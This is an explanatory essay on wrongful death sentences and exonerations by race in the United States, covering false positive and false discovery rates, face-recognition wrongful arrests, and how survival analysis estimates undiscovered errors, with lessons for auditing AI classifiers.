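# Wrongful death sentences by race and what they show about auditing high-stakes AI classifiers for error

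## How death sentences and classifiers go wrong, and what "error rate" means

A wrongful death sentence is one passed on someone who did not commit the crime. The Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that tracks capital punishment in the United States, counts 203 people exonerated after a death sentence since 1973, in 30 states. An exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence, though the exact criteria vary between the organisations that keep lists. More than half of the 203 are Black, compared with about one in seven US residents. These figures alone don't settle whether courts make more mistakes with Black defendants, because the list includes only the mistakes that somebody found, and because "more mistakes" could mean more per resident or more per death sentence.

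The same difficulty arises when someone wants to know whether an AI classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, is wrong more often about one group than another. Courts have a longer record than classifiers do.

### From charge to clemency

A capital case is one in which the prosecution may seek the death penalty. Mistakes can happen before a jury is seated. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stages in a Capital Case* describes how police face heavy pressure to make an arrest after a shocking murder and may show eyewitnesses photographs of people with past offences. Someone with no connection to the crime can become a suspect that way.

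In Texas, according to the state Attorney General's guide *Capital Appeals*, a capital murder case goes to trial after a grand jury (a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a trial) issues an indictment. The trial has two phases. In the guilt phase, the jury decides whether the prosecution has proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt. If it has, the two sides argue in a penalty phase for death or a lesser punishment, usually life in prison. Doubt about guilt can still influence the sentence, although the penalty phase wasn't designed to reopen that question. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) cites interviews with jurors in which lingering doubt about guilt was the strongest available predictor of a life sentence. A doubtful jury may thus save an innocent defendant from execution but still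 send that person to prison for life.

Next is the direct appeal, in which the state's highest criminal court reviews the conviction and the sentence, in most states whether or not the prisoner asks. The judges examine what happened at trial, such as how the lawyers picked the jury and which testimony the trial judge allowed. They can uphold the judgment, reverse the conviction or reverse only the death sentence, according to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Penalty Appeals Process*. If they think a legal error made no difference to the outcome, they may call it harmless and let the result stand. A jury that believed a sincere but mistaken eyewitness has made no legal error, so direct appeal is poorly suited to catching that mistake.

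State post-conviction review covers more, because prisoners can raise matters outside the trial record. Capital Punishment in Context's *Legal Remedies Available to Death Sentenced Individuals*, a teaching guide, lists two of the most common claims, that the defence lawyer was incompetent and that the prosecution withheld evidence that might have helped the defendant. Either can lead to a new trial. Some states have added other ways to raise new facts. Robert Roberson, on Texas death row since 2003 for the death of his small daughter, is asking for a new trial under the state's "junk science" law, which allows challenges to convictions that rest on discredited forensic evidence.

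Then the case can move to the federal courts through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge examines whether the state is holding a prisoner lawfully. State prisoners can argue only that their conviction or sentence violates federal law, which in practice means the Constitution. Since Congress tightened the rules in 1996, prisoners have had one year to file, and federal judges have had to defer to state court decisions. Most prisoners get only one chance at federal habeas review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Habeas Corpus* (2024). A claim that an earlier lawyer forgot to raise is usually lost.

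Courts do not directly decide in any of these reviews whether the prisoner committed the crime. The leading ruling on that gap is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herrera v. Collins* (1993). A Texas jury convicted Leonel Herrera in 1982 of murdering a police officer, on evidence that included an eyewitness, the dying officer's own identification and a handwritten letter. Herrera then pleaded guilty to killing a second officer on the same night. Ten years after the trial, he offered sworn statements that his late brother had fired the shots. Texas allowed only thirty days after sentencing to request a new trial based on new evidence, so he argued in federal court that the Constitution forbids executing an innocent man.

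The Court ruled against Herrera. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal habeas courts sit to prevent unconstitutional imprisonment, not to correct errors of fact. Innocence alone therefore does not entitle a prisoner to federal relief. It can serve only as a "gateway", meaning that a strong showing of innocence may persuade a court to hear another constitutional claim that a procedural rule would have barred. Rehnquist also argued that a second trial ten years later might be no more accurate than the first, because memories fade and witnesses scatter. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, would have had federal judges weigh the new evidence and help a prisoner who was probably innocent. Rehnquist answered that Blackmun had not said what the help would be. The majority also saw little sense in lifting only the death sentence, since a man innocent of murder should not spend his life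 in prison for it. The Court did assume, for the sake of argument, that a truly persuasive showing of innocence might block an execution, but it has never decided whether that is so.

Federal appeals courts disagree about what counts as "new evidence" for the gateway, and on May 4, 2026 the Supreme Court declined a case that raised the question, according to Law360's *IQ Tests And Innocence*. Six weeks earlier the Court had declined to hear an appeal from Rodney Reed, a Texas prisoner who wants DNA tests that he believes could clear him, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Won't Hear DNA Appeal From Texas Death Row Inmate* (2026) reports. The separation between guilt and legal error can also help a prisoner. In June 2026 the Court revived the appeal of Gary Whitton, on Florida's death row since 1992, because the lower court had relied on evidence about blood stains on his boots that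 his jury never saw. The lower court was supposed to review a ruling about the trial, but it had begun to judge Whitton's guilt. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Revive Death-Row Inmate's Appeal Over Conviction* (2026) identifies the evidence as DNA evidence from after the trial.

Clemency is the last stage, and in *Herrera* the Court called it the traditional remedy when evidence of innocence turns up too late. A governor or a board can reduce the sentence or, rarely, pardon the prisoner. Capital Punishment in Context describes clemency as an act of mercy and notes that the prisoner may have no lawyer and no hearing. Governors seldom grant it in death cases, though George Ryan of Illinois spared 167 people at once in 2003. Missouri executed Marcellus Williams in September 2024 after the governor declined to step in. The local prosecutor had asked the courts to throw out the conviction, and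 the DNA on the murder weapon did not match Williams, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

### Three ways for a death sentence to be wrong

A jury can convict an innocent person. A trial can also break the law, whether or not the defendant is guilty. When a higher court sets aside a conviction or sentence for legal error, this is called a reversal, and it doesn't mean the court found the defendant innocent. And a guilty person can have a trial that looks lawful and still be sentenced to death because of their own race or the victim's. Evidence of racially skewed sentencing is extensive. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022), a National Registry of Exonerations report, cites studies in at least 15 states that found defendants charged with killing white victims were more likely to be sentenced to death than those charged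 with killing Black victims, whatever the defendant's race.

The categories overlap in real cases. A prosecutor who hides evidence breaks the law and may also put an innocent person on death row. Judging by those sentencing studies, an innocent defendant accused of killing a white victim is in greater danger of execution than one accused of killing a Black victim. Still, each kind of error needs its own evidence. A court can establish a legal flaw from a transcript, and a statistician can look for racial sentencing by comparing similar crimes, but neither method shows whether the defendant committed the crime. The rest of this discussion is mainly about the conviction of innocent people.

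### Scores and thresholds

A classifier takes in data about a case and returns a category. Many classifiers first score how strongly the data point to a category, then flag the case if the score is above a threshold.

In a police investigation, face recognition software compares an image from a security camera with a database of stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. Pairs above the threshold go to an investigator as possible matches, and police may arrest the person in the photograph. If the match was wrong, they can release that person but cannot undo the time spent in jail. In war, a targeting system can score people by how closely their movements or contacts resemble those of enemy fighters, and recommend attacking those with high scores. If nobody catches a mistake before the strike, it cannot be remedied.

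Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more of the people the operator is looking for but also flags more of everyone else, and raising it does the reverse. Juries don't use a number, but "beyond a reasonable doubt" is also a threshold, and the law deliberately sets it high. An engineer can run a classifier again on people whose true status is already on record and count the mistakes. An independent and reliable record of the right answer is called ground truth. A jury decides its case once, and usually nobody has the ground truth to check the verdict against.

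### Counting the errors

Suppose someone did have it, and that 1,000 people are on trial for murder, 900 of them guilty and 100 innocent. The base rate is the share who truly belong in the category, here the 90% who are guilty. The juries convict 800 people and acquit 200, as follows.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 768 (correct) | 32 (false positives) | 800 |
| Acquitted | 132 (false negatives) | 68 (correct) | 200 |
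| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

For a classifier, "flagged" takes the place of "convicted". A false positive is a person wrongly put in the harmful category, and there are 32 of them. How bad that is depends on the number they are divided by.

A headline could call any of four rates "the error rate". The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be convicted whom juries convict anyway, here 32 out of 100, or 32%. The false discovery rate is the share of convicted people who should not have been convicted, here the same 32 people out of 800, or 4%. An innocent defendant waiting for the verdict has reason to care about the first rate, while a governor looking at a prison full of convicted murderers wants to know the second. The false negative rate is the share of guilty people whom juries let go, here 132 out of 900, or about 15%. The overall rate of wrong verdicts is 164 out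 of 1,000, or 16.4%, which counts freeing a murderer and convicting an innocent person as equal mistakes.

The false discovery rate can also be much higher than the false positive rate. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted by the police, and the software flags 8 of those 10 along with 20 other people. Its false positive rate is 20 out of 990, about 2%, and its false discovery rate is 20 out of 28, about 71%, mostly because the base rate is low. The effect of base rates is also why a system generally cannot equalise every error rate between groups whose base rates differ.

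### What the published figures measure

In the best-known estimate for death row, Gross and colleagues concluded that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 through 2004 were innocent. Their statistical method accounts for errors that haven't been discovered. The estimate is a false discovery rate because its denominator is death sentences. Calculating an innocent defendant's chance of being sentenced to death would require knowing how many innocent people faced capital charges and went free. If 320 innocent people had stood trial in the invented group instead of 100, and juries had still convicted 32 of them along with the same 768 guilty people, the false discovery rate would have stayed at 4%, but the false positive rate would have fallen from 32% to 10%.

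Justice Antonin Scalia once gave a much lower error rate for American criminal convictions, 0.027%. He also divided wrongful convictions by convictions, but he counted only known exonerations, nearly all of them in murder and rape cases, and divided by felony convictions of every kind, including car theft and tax evasion. Gross and colleagues rightly call the claim "silly". About 95% of felony convictions rest on negotiated guilty pleas, and hardly anyone looks at those cases again. A calculation like Scalia's works only if the discovery rate, the share of all errors that anybody finds and records, is close to 100%. Even on death row, where lawyers look hardest, the authorities had exonerated just 1.6% of the prisoners in the study by the end of 2004.

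The figures on race use different denominators. In the Registry's report, Gross and colleagues compare known exonerations per head of population and estimate that an innocent Black person is about seven and a half times as likely to be convicted of murder as an innocent white person. Almost everyone is innocent of murder, so this comes close to comparing false positive rates, with every resident counted as someone the courts should not convict. The comparison covers every step from the first police suspicion to the verdict.

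The number of wrongful convictions per resident can differ greatly between two groups even when verdicts are equally reliable. Suppose two towns each have 100,000 people. Juries convict 70 people of murder in one and 10 in the other, and one conviction in ten is wrong in both. The first town has seven innocent prisoners and the second has one, so a resident of the first is seven times as likely to be wrongly convicted.

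According to the same report, Black people convicted of murder are about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder. This estimate compares false discovery rates, which have convictions as the denominator, and depends on the assumption that innocent Black prisoners have no easier path to exoneration than anyone else. Its comparison group is everyone else convicted of murder, including Hispanic prisoners, whereas the 7.5 figure compares Black people only with white people. On the Registry's figures, Black people are more than seven times as likely as white people to be in prison for murder. Dividing 7.5 by that ratio puts the Black and white false discovery rates within about a tenth of each other, so much of the 80% seems to come from the contrast with Hispanic and other prisoners. The division is rough because the prison figure is a count from a single day at the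 end of 2019, while the exonerations stem from convictions over several decades.

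## Lists of known errors: exonerations by race and wrongful arrests after face matches

Most of the evidence on race and wrongful death sentences starts from two lists, neither kept by a court or government agency. The Death Penalty Information Center (DPI) lists people cleared after a death sentence. The National Registry of Exonerations, a joint project of three American universities, lists people cleared after a conviction for any crime. The two organisations define "cleared" slightly differently.

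### How a case gets onto a list

The Death Penalty Information Center (DPI) began its list after a House subcommittee heard four exonerees testify in 1993 and its chairman, Don Edwards, asked DPI how often such cases occurred. DPI's staff found 48, according to its report *The Innocence Epidemic* (2021). Five of them were hard to classify, including three prisoners who had been released only by pleading guilty or no contest to a lesser offence. DPI decided not to judge innocence itself and adopted a rule based on what officials did. DPI's *For Inclusion on DPI's Innocence List* requires that, after the death sentence, the person was acquitted of every charge related to the crime, had all those charges dismissed, or received a complete pardon based on evidence of innocence. The release must date from 1973 or later.

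The National Registry of Exonerations starts in 1989 and, unlike DPI, counts an acquittal, dismissal or pardon only if it came after new evidence of innocence (*Interpreting Registry Data*). This usually means evidence that the trial jury never heard, and it need not be the official reason for the decision. If an appeal court acquits a prisoner because the trial evidence was insufficient, DPI will list the case, but the Registry won't unless there is also new evidence of innocence. Insufficient evidence played a part in 17 of the first 185 cases on DPI's list, eight of them in Florida.

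The Death Penalty Information Center (DPI) now counts 203 exonerations, though two of its pages also give the total as 202. Its September 2026 page and its main page on the subject, *Innocence*, as seen in late November, both list 203 among the headline facts and give 202 further down, in a sentence that nobody seems to have updated.

*US Death-Sentence Census, 1972–2025* (Baumgartner, 2026), a database that the political scientist Frank Baumgartner built with his students, contains 9,052 original death sentences. Dividing the 203 exonerations by that total gives a recorded false discovery rate of 2.2%, about half the 4.1% that Gross and colleagues estimated after allowing for undiscovered errors.

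The National Registry of Exonerations listed 3,754 exonerations in December 2025. Its count for the latest year is always too low. By April 6, 2026 it had found 97 exonerations for 2025, according to its annual report, quoted in Harold Levy (2026), *April 14*. The Registry expects that number to rise, because it had already added eleven cases to the 147 it first reported for 2024. DPI has missed cases for much longer. In a project begun in 2017 to trace every death sentence since 1972, it found eleven old exonerations it had overlooked, which raised its total from 174 to 185. The courts had already publicly cleared these people, but DPI took decades to find them, even though it is devoted to finding such cases.

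### Race, waiting and misconduct

*Fatal Flaws* (2025), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union, counts 108 Black people (54%) among the first 200 on DPI's list. The share for murder is almost the same in the Registry's 2022 report by Gross and colleagues, with 638 Black people among 1,167 exonerees (55%). The report gives 628 in one place, but 638 is right because the report's three sentence groups (74 people sentenced to death, 294 to life and 270 to shorter terms) add up to 638, and 628 would be 54%, not the 55% in the text. The report also gives the Black share of exonerees sentenced to death as 56%, but 74 out of 134 is 55%.

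Exonerees in the first 200 cases spent an average of 13 years under a death sentence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (DPI, 2024). The wait has been growing, and averaged 38.7 years for those cleared in 2024. DPI's 2021 review found that clearing a Black prisoner took 4.3 years longer on average than clearing a white one, and that Black people accounted for 12 of the 13 cases that took thirty years or more. In the Registry's murder cases, with or without a death sentence, the average is about 16 years for Black exonerees and 13 for white ones.

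Misconduct by police, prosecutors or other officials is common on both lists, and more common in the cases of Black exonerees. DPI's 2021 review found it in 78.8% of cases with Black defendants and 58.2% of those with white defendants. In the Registry's death-row cases, the figures are 85% and 70%. DPI's September 2026 page gives 87% and 67%, but these can hardly describe its own list, because the same page reports misconduct in 70.5% of all death-row exonerations. Together, those figures would mean almost no misconduct in the Hispanic and other cases, yet the 2021 review found it in more than two-thirds of the Hispanic ones. The 2021 figures are therefore more reliable for DPI's list.

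Police account for most of the difference in misconduct by the defendant's race. In the Registry's murder cases, prosecutors committed misconduct at nearly the same rate whether the defendant was Black (48%) or white (45%), but police did so in 58% of cases with Black defendants and 38% of cases with white defendants. Officers or other officials used violence or threats against a witness in 17% of cases with Black defendants and 7% of cases with white defendants.

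These percentages cover only errors that somebody found, and finding misconduct takes time. DPI recorded misconduct in 56% of the cases that took ten years or less to resolve and in 88% of those that took 21 to 30 years. Hidden evidence may keep an innocent person in prison longer, or a longer case may simply give lawyers more time to find what officials hid. Gross and colleagues report that Black exonerees wait longer, which is a plausible reason why misconduct would come to light more readily in their cases, although they write in a footnote that they can think of none. Misconduct doesn't fully explain the longer wait, because among exonerees with no known misconduct, Black people still waited two years longer (13.3 years against 11.3).

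### What to compare 55% with

The Black share of exonerees means little unless it is compared with the Black share of a larger group, and the resulting ratio varies by a factor of nearly five depending on the group chosen.

The Registry's figure that Black people in prison for murder are "80% more likely to be innocent" than others in prison for murder comes from comparing exoneration rates. Black people make up 40% of people in prison for murder and 55% of exonerees. With hypothetical totals of 1,000 prisoners and 100 exonerees, there would be 55 exonerees for 400 Black prisoners, or 13.75 per hundred, and 45 for 600 other prisoners, or 7.5 per hundred. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second. The totals don't affect this ratio because they cancel out, leaving (55/40)/(45/60).

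The same calculation works for the whole population, which is 13.6% Black, and for everyone sentenced to death. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty Census*, with data to mid-2022, reports that Black people were 41.7% of those sentenced to death and 54.0% of those exonerated.

| Compared with | Black share of that group | Black share of exonerees | Black people's exoneration rate, as a multiple of everyone else's |
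|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 13.6% | 55% (all murder cases) | 7.8 |
| People in prison for murder | 40% | 55% (all murder cases) | 1.8 |
| People sentenced to death since 1972 | 41.7% | 54% (death row) | 1.6 |

The first row shows the risk to an innocent Black resident, and the other two show how far to trust a murder conviction or a death sentence. Those two cannot detect unfairness in who ends up before a court. Their benchmark also includes innocent prisoners who have not been discovered, so if police sent more innocent Black people to prison and nobody ever cleared them, the 40% would rise and the ratio of 1.8 would fall.

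The ratios in the last two rows measure error only if innocent people of every race are equally likely to be cleared. If Black and other prisoners were equally often innocent, but innocent Black prisoners were 1.8 times as likely to be exonerated, the table would look the same. Gross and colleagues think such an advantage is improbable, but that claim needs evidence from outside the lists.

The death-sentence row is the best matched of the three, since nearly all the exonerees are counted among those sentenced. The exceptions include four people in Florida who were convicted under laws older than the census. The row also shows a clearer difference between Black and white people than the prison figures do. For murder convictions in general, the Black and white exoneration rates are within about a tenth of each other. Among people sentenced to death, DPI's shares imply that the Black rate is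 about 1.7 times the white one. White people are 35.8% of exonerees and 47.2% of those sentenced, while Hispanic people are 8.6% of exonerees and 8.9% of those sentenced. Across roughly 9,000 death sentences, the lists record an exoneration for about 2.7% of Black prisoners and 1.7% of everyone else.

These ratios can change as the list of exonerations grows. The 2017 edition of the National Registry of Exonerations' *Race and Wrongful Convictions* said that Black people convicted of murder were about 50% more likely to be innocent than others, and five years later the figure was 80%. The figure rose because the list had grown, not because verdicts from past decades had become less reliable. Many of the new names were Black prisoners whose decades-old cases had gone before conviction integrity units, the teams that some big-city prosecutors have set up to re-examine their own offices' convictions.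 With a benchmark of 40%, an increase in the Black share of exonerees from 50% to 55% raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.8.

Errors also come in clusters. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had 15 of the 185 exonerations in DPI's 2021 review, more than twice as many as any other county, and 13 of the 15 exonerees were Black. Detectives there had tortured or coerced suspects into confessing. Without those 15 cases, the Black share of the first 200 exonerations would fall from 54% to 51%. An auditor of a classifier would also want to know whether its errors are spread across the system or come from one police department that misuses it.

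### The race of the victim

About 13% of murders by Black people have white victims, but 26% of Black murder exonerees (168 of 638) had been convicted of killing white people. Gross and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain most or all of the racial gap in murder exonerations that remains after allowing for homicide rates. By a rough calculation, Black defendants' white-victim cases would have produced about 70 exonerees instead of 168 if they had gone wrong only as often as the defendants' other cases. Removing the extra 98 lowers the ratio between Black people and all other murder prisoners from 1.8 to about 1.5, so the victim's race accounts for a little over a third of that gap. It could account for all of the gap between Black and white people, which was already small.

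Even that may be an overestimate, because the 13% is a share of murders in 2014 alone. If police solve more murders when the victim is white, then white-victim cases make up more than 13% of Black people's convictions, and the excess is smaller.

The lists contain no evidence that a death sentence for killing a white person is more likely to be mistaken than any other. Two-thirds of the Registry's death-row exonerees (89 of 134) had been convicted in cases with a white victim, compared with 46% of all murder exonerees, and an estimated 38% of murder victims are white. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *Race and the Death Penalty* reports that 72% of all death sentences from 1972 to 2025 were in cases with at least one white victim, so these cases are slightly underrepresented among death-row exonerations. The victim's race strongly affects who is sentenced to death, and the innocent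 are sentenced in the same pattern as the guilty.

### Who counts as innocent

Critics of DPI's list say that many of the people on it were never shown to be innocent. Justice Antonin Scalia made this criticism most prominently in his concurrence in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), a Supreme Court case about the Kansas death penalty, where he complained of the "mischaracterization of reversible error as actual innocence". An acquittal at a second trial means that the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, which can happen after fifteen years of appeals because a witness has died. Joshua Marquis, then a district attorney in Oregon, made a similar argument in the *New York Times* that year, and Scalia took from him the 0.027% error rate that Gross and colleagues later called silly.

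Richard Dieter, who directed DPI at the time, answered the objection in a 2009 *Baltimore Sun* column. He wrote that to exonerate is to lift a burden, and that the system that had imposed the guilt had lifted all of it. DPI leaves out people who remain guilty of a lesser charge from the same events. Dieter conceded that the list is not a "god-like determination" of what happened at the crime, but he thought nobody could make one, and that a prosecutor's continued suspicion does not make a person any less innocent in law.

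Dieter's reply defends the word "exonerated" well, but it gives less support for treating the list as ground truth, because it grants Scalia's point that a person can be legally cleared without being factually innocent. Timothy Hennis is an example from Baumgartner's codebook. A North Carolina court sentenced him to death in 1986, and he was exonerated there in 1989. In 2010 the US military sentenced him to death on the same underlying facts, and he is now on its death row.

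But relying on what prosecutors believe would be worse. In 1984 a North Carolina court sentenced Henry McCollum, 19, and his half-brother Leon Brown, 15, to death for the rape and murder of an eleven-year-old girl. Both were intellectually disabled, and both had confessed under pressure from police. No physical evidence connected them to the crime. Decades later a state innocence commission established that DNA on a cigarette butt from the scene came from Roscoe Artis, who raped and killed an 18-year-old woman in the same county about a month after the two confessed. Police had suspected Artis in 1984 and asked for his fingerprints to be compared with those on beer cans at the scene, but they hid the request from the defence. McCollum and Brown went free in 2014, after nearly 31 years, and the governor pardoned them the next year. The prosecutor who sent them to death row told the *New York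 Times* that they were "absolutely" guilty.

People who work on exonerations don't agree on what counts as one. NYU Law's *Exoneration* (2026), a conversation with two lawyers who have run conviction integrity units, starts by noting that no universal definition exists. It describes a court's complaint that a district attorney's office, by conceding relief to prisoners who were not always innocent, gave the "false impression" that all its cases were exonerations.

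The dispute matters more for the total than for the racial comparison. Removing doubtful cases would lower the Black share only if those cases were more often Black than the rest. Of the first 200 people listed, 108 are Black. Critics would have to remove about 42 of them, and none of the other 92 people, to bring the Black share down to 41.7%, the Black share of death sentences.

DPI says its rule also excludes dozens of innocent people who took a plea to get out of prison. In September 2026 Justin Wolfe, a former death-row prisoner, left a Virginia prison after pleading guilty to distributing marijuana and entering an Alford plea (a guilty plea by someone who still maintains innocence) to soliciting a robbery. Oklahoma had sentenced Richard Glossip to death over a 1997 murder, and he had been out on bail since May. In November he pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact, and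 the state dropped the murder charge. He still says he is innocent. In October the governor of Alabama commuted Toforest Johnson's death sentence to life without parole, saying she was concerned about the lack of direct evidence. None of these outcomes meets DPI's criteria, whether or not the men are innocent.

### Executed prisoners and pending cases

Marcellus Williams, whom Missouri executed in 2024, is not on DPI's list of exonerees and almost certainly never will be. Getting onto the list requires an official to act, and after an execution a court has no appeal to hear and a governor has no sentence to lift. Posthumous exoneration is possible in principle. The Registry has a code for it, and British courts quashed the murder convictions of Derek Bentley and Mahmood Hussein Mattan long after they were hanged. DPI keeps a separate set of profiles, now 21, of people executed despite serious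 doubts about their guilt, and it counts Williams among those executed despite credible evidence of innocence.

Baumgartner's census gives each death sentence one final outcome, with separate codes for "executed" and "exonerated". If Williams was innocent, his case is in the denominator of the 2.2% as a death sentence but missing from the numerator as an error, just as a correct conviction would be.

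The ratio of exonerations to executions, which advocates often cite, is not an error rate. DPI says that one person has been exonerated for every eight executed. A report described in *Ohio exonerates 1 death row inmate for every 5 it executes* gives 12 exonerations in that state, most recently that of Elwood Jones in December 2025, and 56 executions since 1981. If a state stopped executing people but kept exonerating them, its ratio would rise every year even if it made no new mistakes.

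Robert Roberson is in neither group, and for now his case counts as a death sentence with no known error. Texas had set his execution for October 16, 2025, and the state's highest criminal court stayed it within a week of that date, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). The court had recently thrown out another conviction based on shaken baby syndrome, the diagnosis used against him. Defence experts now attribute his daughter's death to undiagnosed pneumonia, while the Texas Attorney General's office still calls it a homicide. The case went back to the trial court, where a judge was weighing a new trial in spring 2026. Roberson was still seeking exoneration in June, according to The Marshall Project's *How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken* (2026), and the Death Penalty Information Center's September account lists no ruling since.

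### Wrongful arrests after a face match

The closest equivalent to an exoneration list for an AI classifier is the tally of people whom police have arrested because face recognition software matched them with someone else. No government agency keeps this tally, so reporters and civil-rights lawyers add cases as they hear of them, usually because the person sues. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025, counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. The press has reported others since. For example, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure in 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

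Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face match are Black. When the Innocence Project, which represents wrongly convicted prisoners, had counted seven cases, six involved Black people. The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera with his old driving-licence photograph. Police had then shown a photo line-up to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked out Williams. Williams spent about thirty hours in custody.

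Lists of known errors are best at showing how an error happens. In this case, the line-up looked like a second, independent piece of evidence but wasn't. Software that searches millions of photographs for a resemblance will return someone who resembles the suspect, and a witness may then choose that person because of the same resemblance. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, just as the McCollum and Brown case is enough to show that police can obtain two false confessions to one murder.

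The list of known wrongful arrests can't give an error rate. Six Black people out of seven, compared with the US population, gives a ratio of about 38, far higher than anything in the exoneration data, but the population is a poor benchmark because police don't run searches on everyone. The right comparison would be with the people whose images police searched, or with those the software returned as possible matches, but for most departments nobody outside has those numbers. Three of the known cases come from Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black, so a tool that made mistakes at the same rate for every race would still produce mostly Black victims there. The software may also be less accurate on Black faces, which controlled tests can measure. A list of seven or eight arrests can't separate these two explanations, and one more white victim would have lowered the Black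 share from 86% to 75%.

A short list of known wrongful arrests doesn't show that they are rare either. Police often leave the software out of their reports, so a person who spends a night in jail before the charges are dropped may never learn that a face match led to the arrest. Someone who pleads guilty to get home sooner will not appear on the list. Even among death-row prisoners, who have lawyers to reopen their cases, DPI overlooked eleven exonerations. A targeting system in war presents a problem closer to the Marcellus Williams case, because the person who could have contested the decision is dead.

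Estimating an error rate from the tally would also require a record of the cases with no known error. Detroit agreed to start compiling such a record in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. The settlement requires the police department to audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, whether or not anyone has complained.

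## Estimating the wrongful death sentences that were never discovered

Known errors can be used to estimate unknown ones if it is clear which cases were searched thoroughly and which were barely searched. Death sentences in the United States come close to meeting that condition. Almost everyone on death row has a lawyer, the courts review each case several times, and officials dread executing the wrong person. Other prisoners get much less attention. Gross and colleagues point out that death sentences made up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of the known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Capital juries are surely not a hundred times more likely than other juries to convict an innocent person, so most of the difference must come from how closely the cases are examined after conviction.

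Their 2014 estimate uses that difference. They asked what share of people sentenced to death would eventually have been exonerated if all of them had stayed on death row, where prisoners have lawyers and repeated reviews of their cases.

### Why 1.6% is too low

They started from federal records of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between January 1973 and December 2004. The records show when and why each person left death row. They added 117 exonerations from the Death Penalty Information Center's list, 108 of which they could match to individual federal records.

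By the end of 2004, states had executed 943 of the 7,482 (12.6%), and another 298 had died on death row by suicide or from natural causes. Courts or governors had taken 2,675 people (35.8%) off death row without exonerating them, and 3,449 (46.1%) were still there. The remaining 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated.

That percentage would miss many innocent prisoners who had not yet been exonerated. Exonerations after a death sentence had taken 10.1 years on average, and many of the people still on death row had arrived only a year or two before the count. In a 2008 paper, Gross and O'Brien allowed for this delay by counting only sentences from 1973 to 1989, which had all had at least fifteen years to end in exoneration, and found a rate of 2.3%. But waiting longer doesn't help identify innocent people who had already left death row, because hardly anyone was still looking at their cases.

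### What happens to an innocent prisoner who leaves death row

Most people sentenced to death don't stay on death row. A court overturns the sentence or a governor commutes it, and they go to an ordinary prison for life. Lawyers and judges then focus mostly on the prisoners who still face execution.

To measure the effect, Gross and colleagues sorted the 117 exonerations by whether the prisoner still faced execution when the successful proceedings began. In 107 cases the prisoner did, and in 10 the threat had been removed. People moved off death row made up more than a third of everyone sentenced to death and had generally been in prison longer than those who stayed, but they account for only 8.5% of the exonerations.

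Some cases fall on both sides of that line. Louisiana sentenced John Thompson to death in 1985. In 2001 he asked for a new trial based on new evidence, but the court only reduced his sentence to life. He won his appeal and was acquitted in 2003. The study counts his exoneration as one under threat of execution because the proceedings that freed him started while he was on death row. That seems right, although counting such cases the other way would have made the contrast smaller.

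In a regression model that compares prisoners the same length of time after conviction, those who had been resentenced and taken off death row were exonerated at 0.131 times the rate of those still on it, a reduction of about 87% (95% confidence interval, 73% to 94%).

Judges and governors openly treat doubt about guilt as a reason to spare someone, which suggests that resentencing tends to go to people whose guilt is in doubt. If courts instead mostly resentenced people who were plainly guilty, that could explain the drop, because few exonerations would follow however hard anyone looked.

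### From 1.6% to 4.1%

Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods best known from medicine, where researchers often cannot follow every patient until death. In a cancer trial, some patients move away and others are still alive when the study closes. Counting either group as cured would be wrong, so researchers include each patient only for the time they were observed. Statisticians call this censoring.

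In the death-row study, exoneration takes the place of death from the disease, so a prisoner "survives" until exonerated. Observation ends when a prisoner leaves death row through execution, natural death or resentencing, or when the study ends in 2004. A prisoner resentenced to life after six years contributes six years under full scrutiny without an exoneration. Any later years without an exoneration don't count as evidence of guilt, because the scrutiny had ended.

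The method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each period, it divides the number of people exonerated, *d*, by the number on death row when the period began, *n*. The share not exonerated in that period is 1 − *d*/*n*, and multiplying these shares together gives the proportion who would still be on death row if exoneration were the only way to leave. The following example uses an invented group of 1,000 people sentenced to death.

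| Years since conviction | On death row at the start | Exonerated | Left for other reasons, or study ended | Chance of exoneration in this period | Not yet exonerated, had everyone stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,000 | 6 | 494 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 5–10 | 500 | 5 | 245 | 1.0% | 98.4% |
| 10–15 | 250 | 3 | 97 | 1.2% | 97.2% |
| 15–20 | 150 | 2 | 48 | 1.3% | 95.9% |

Sixteen of the 1,000 people, or 1.6%, were exonerated. But the two exonerees in the last row came from only 150 people, so the calculation counts them as 2 out of 150 rather than 2 out of 1,000. The last column ends at 95.9%, so about 4.1% would have won exoneration if everyone had stayed on death row for twenty years. In effect, the method assumes that the 494 people who left in the first row would otherwise have been exonerated at the same rate as the 500 who stayed.

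In the real data, the estimate reaches 4.1% at 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The interval reflects the uncertainty from the small number of exonerations, but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

If 4.1% of the 7,482 people sentenced to death were innocent, that is about 307 people. The authorities exonerated 117 of them, a discovery rate of about 38%. The other 190 or so were dead, serving life or still on death row.

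### How far to trust the 4.1%

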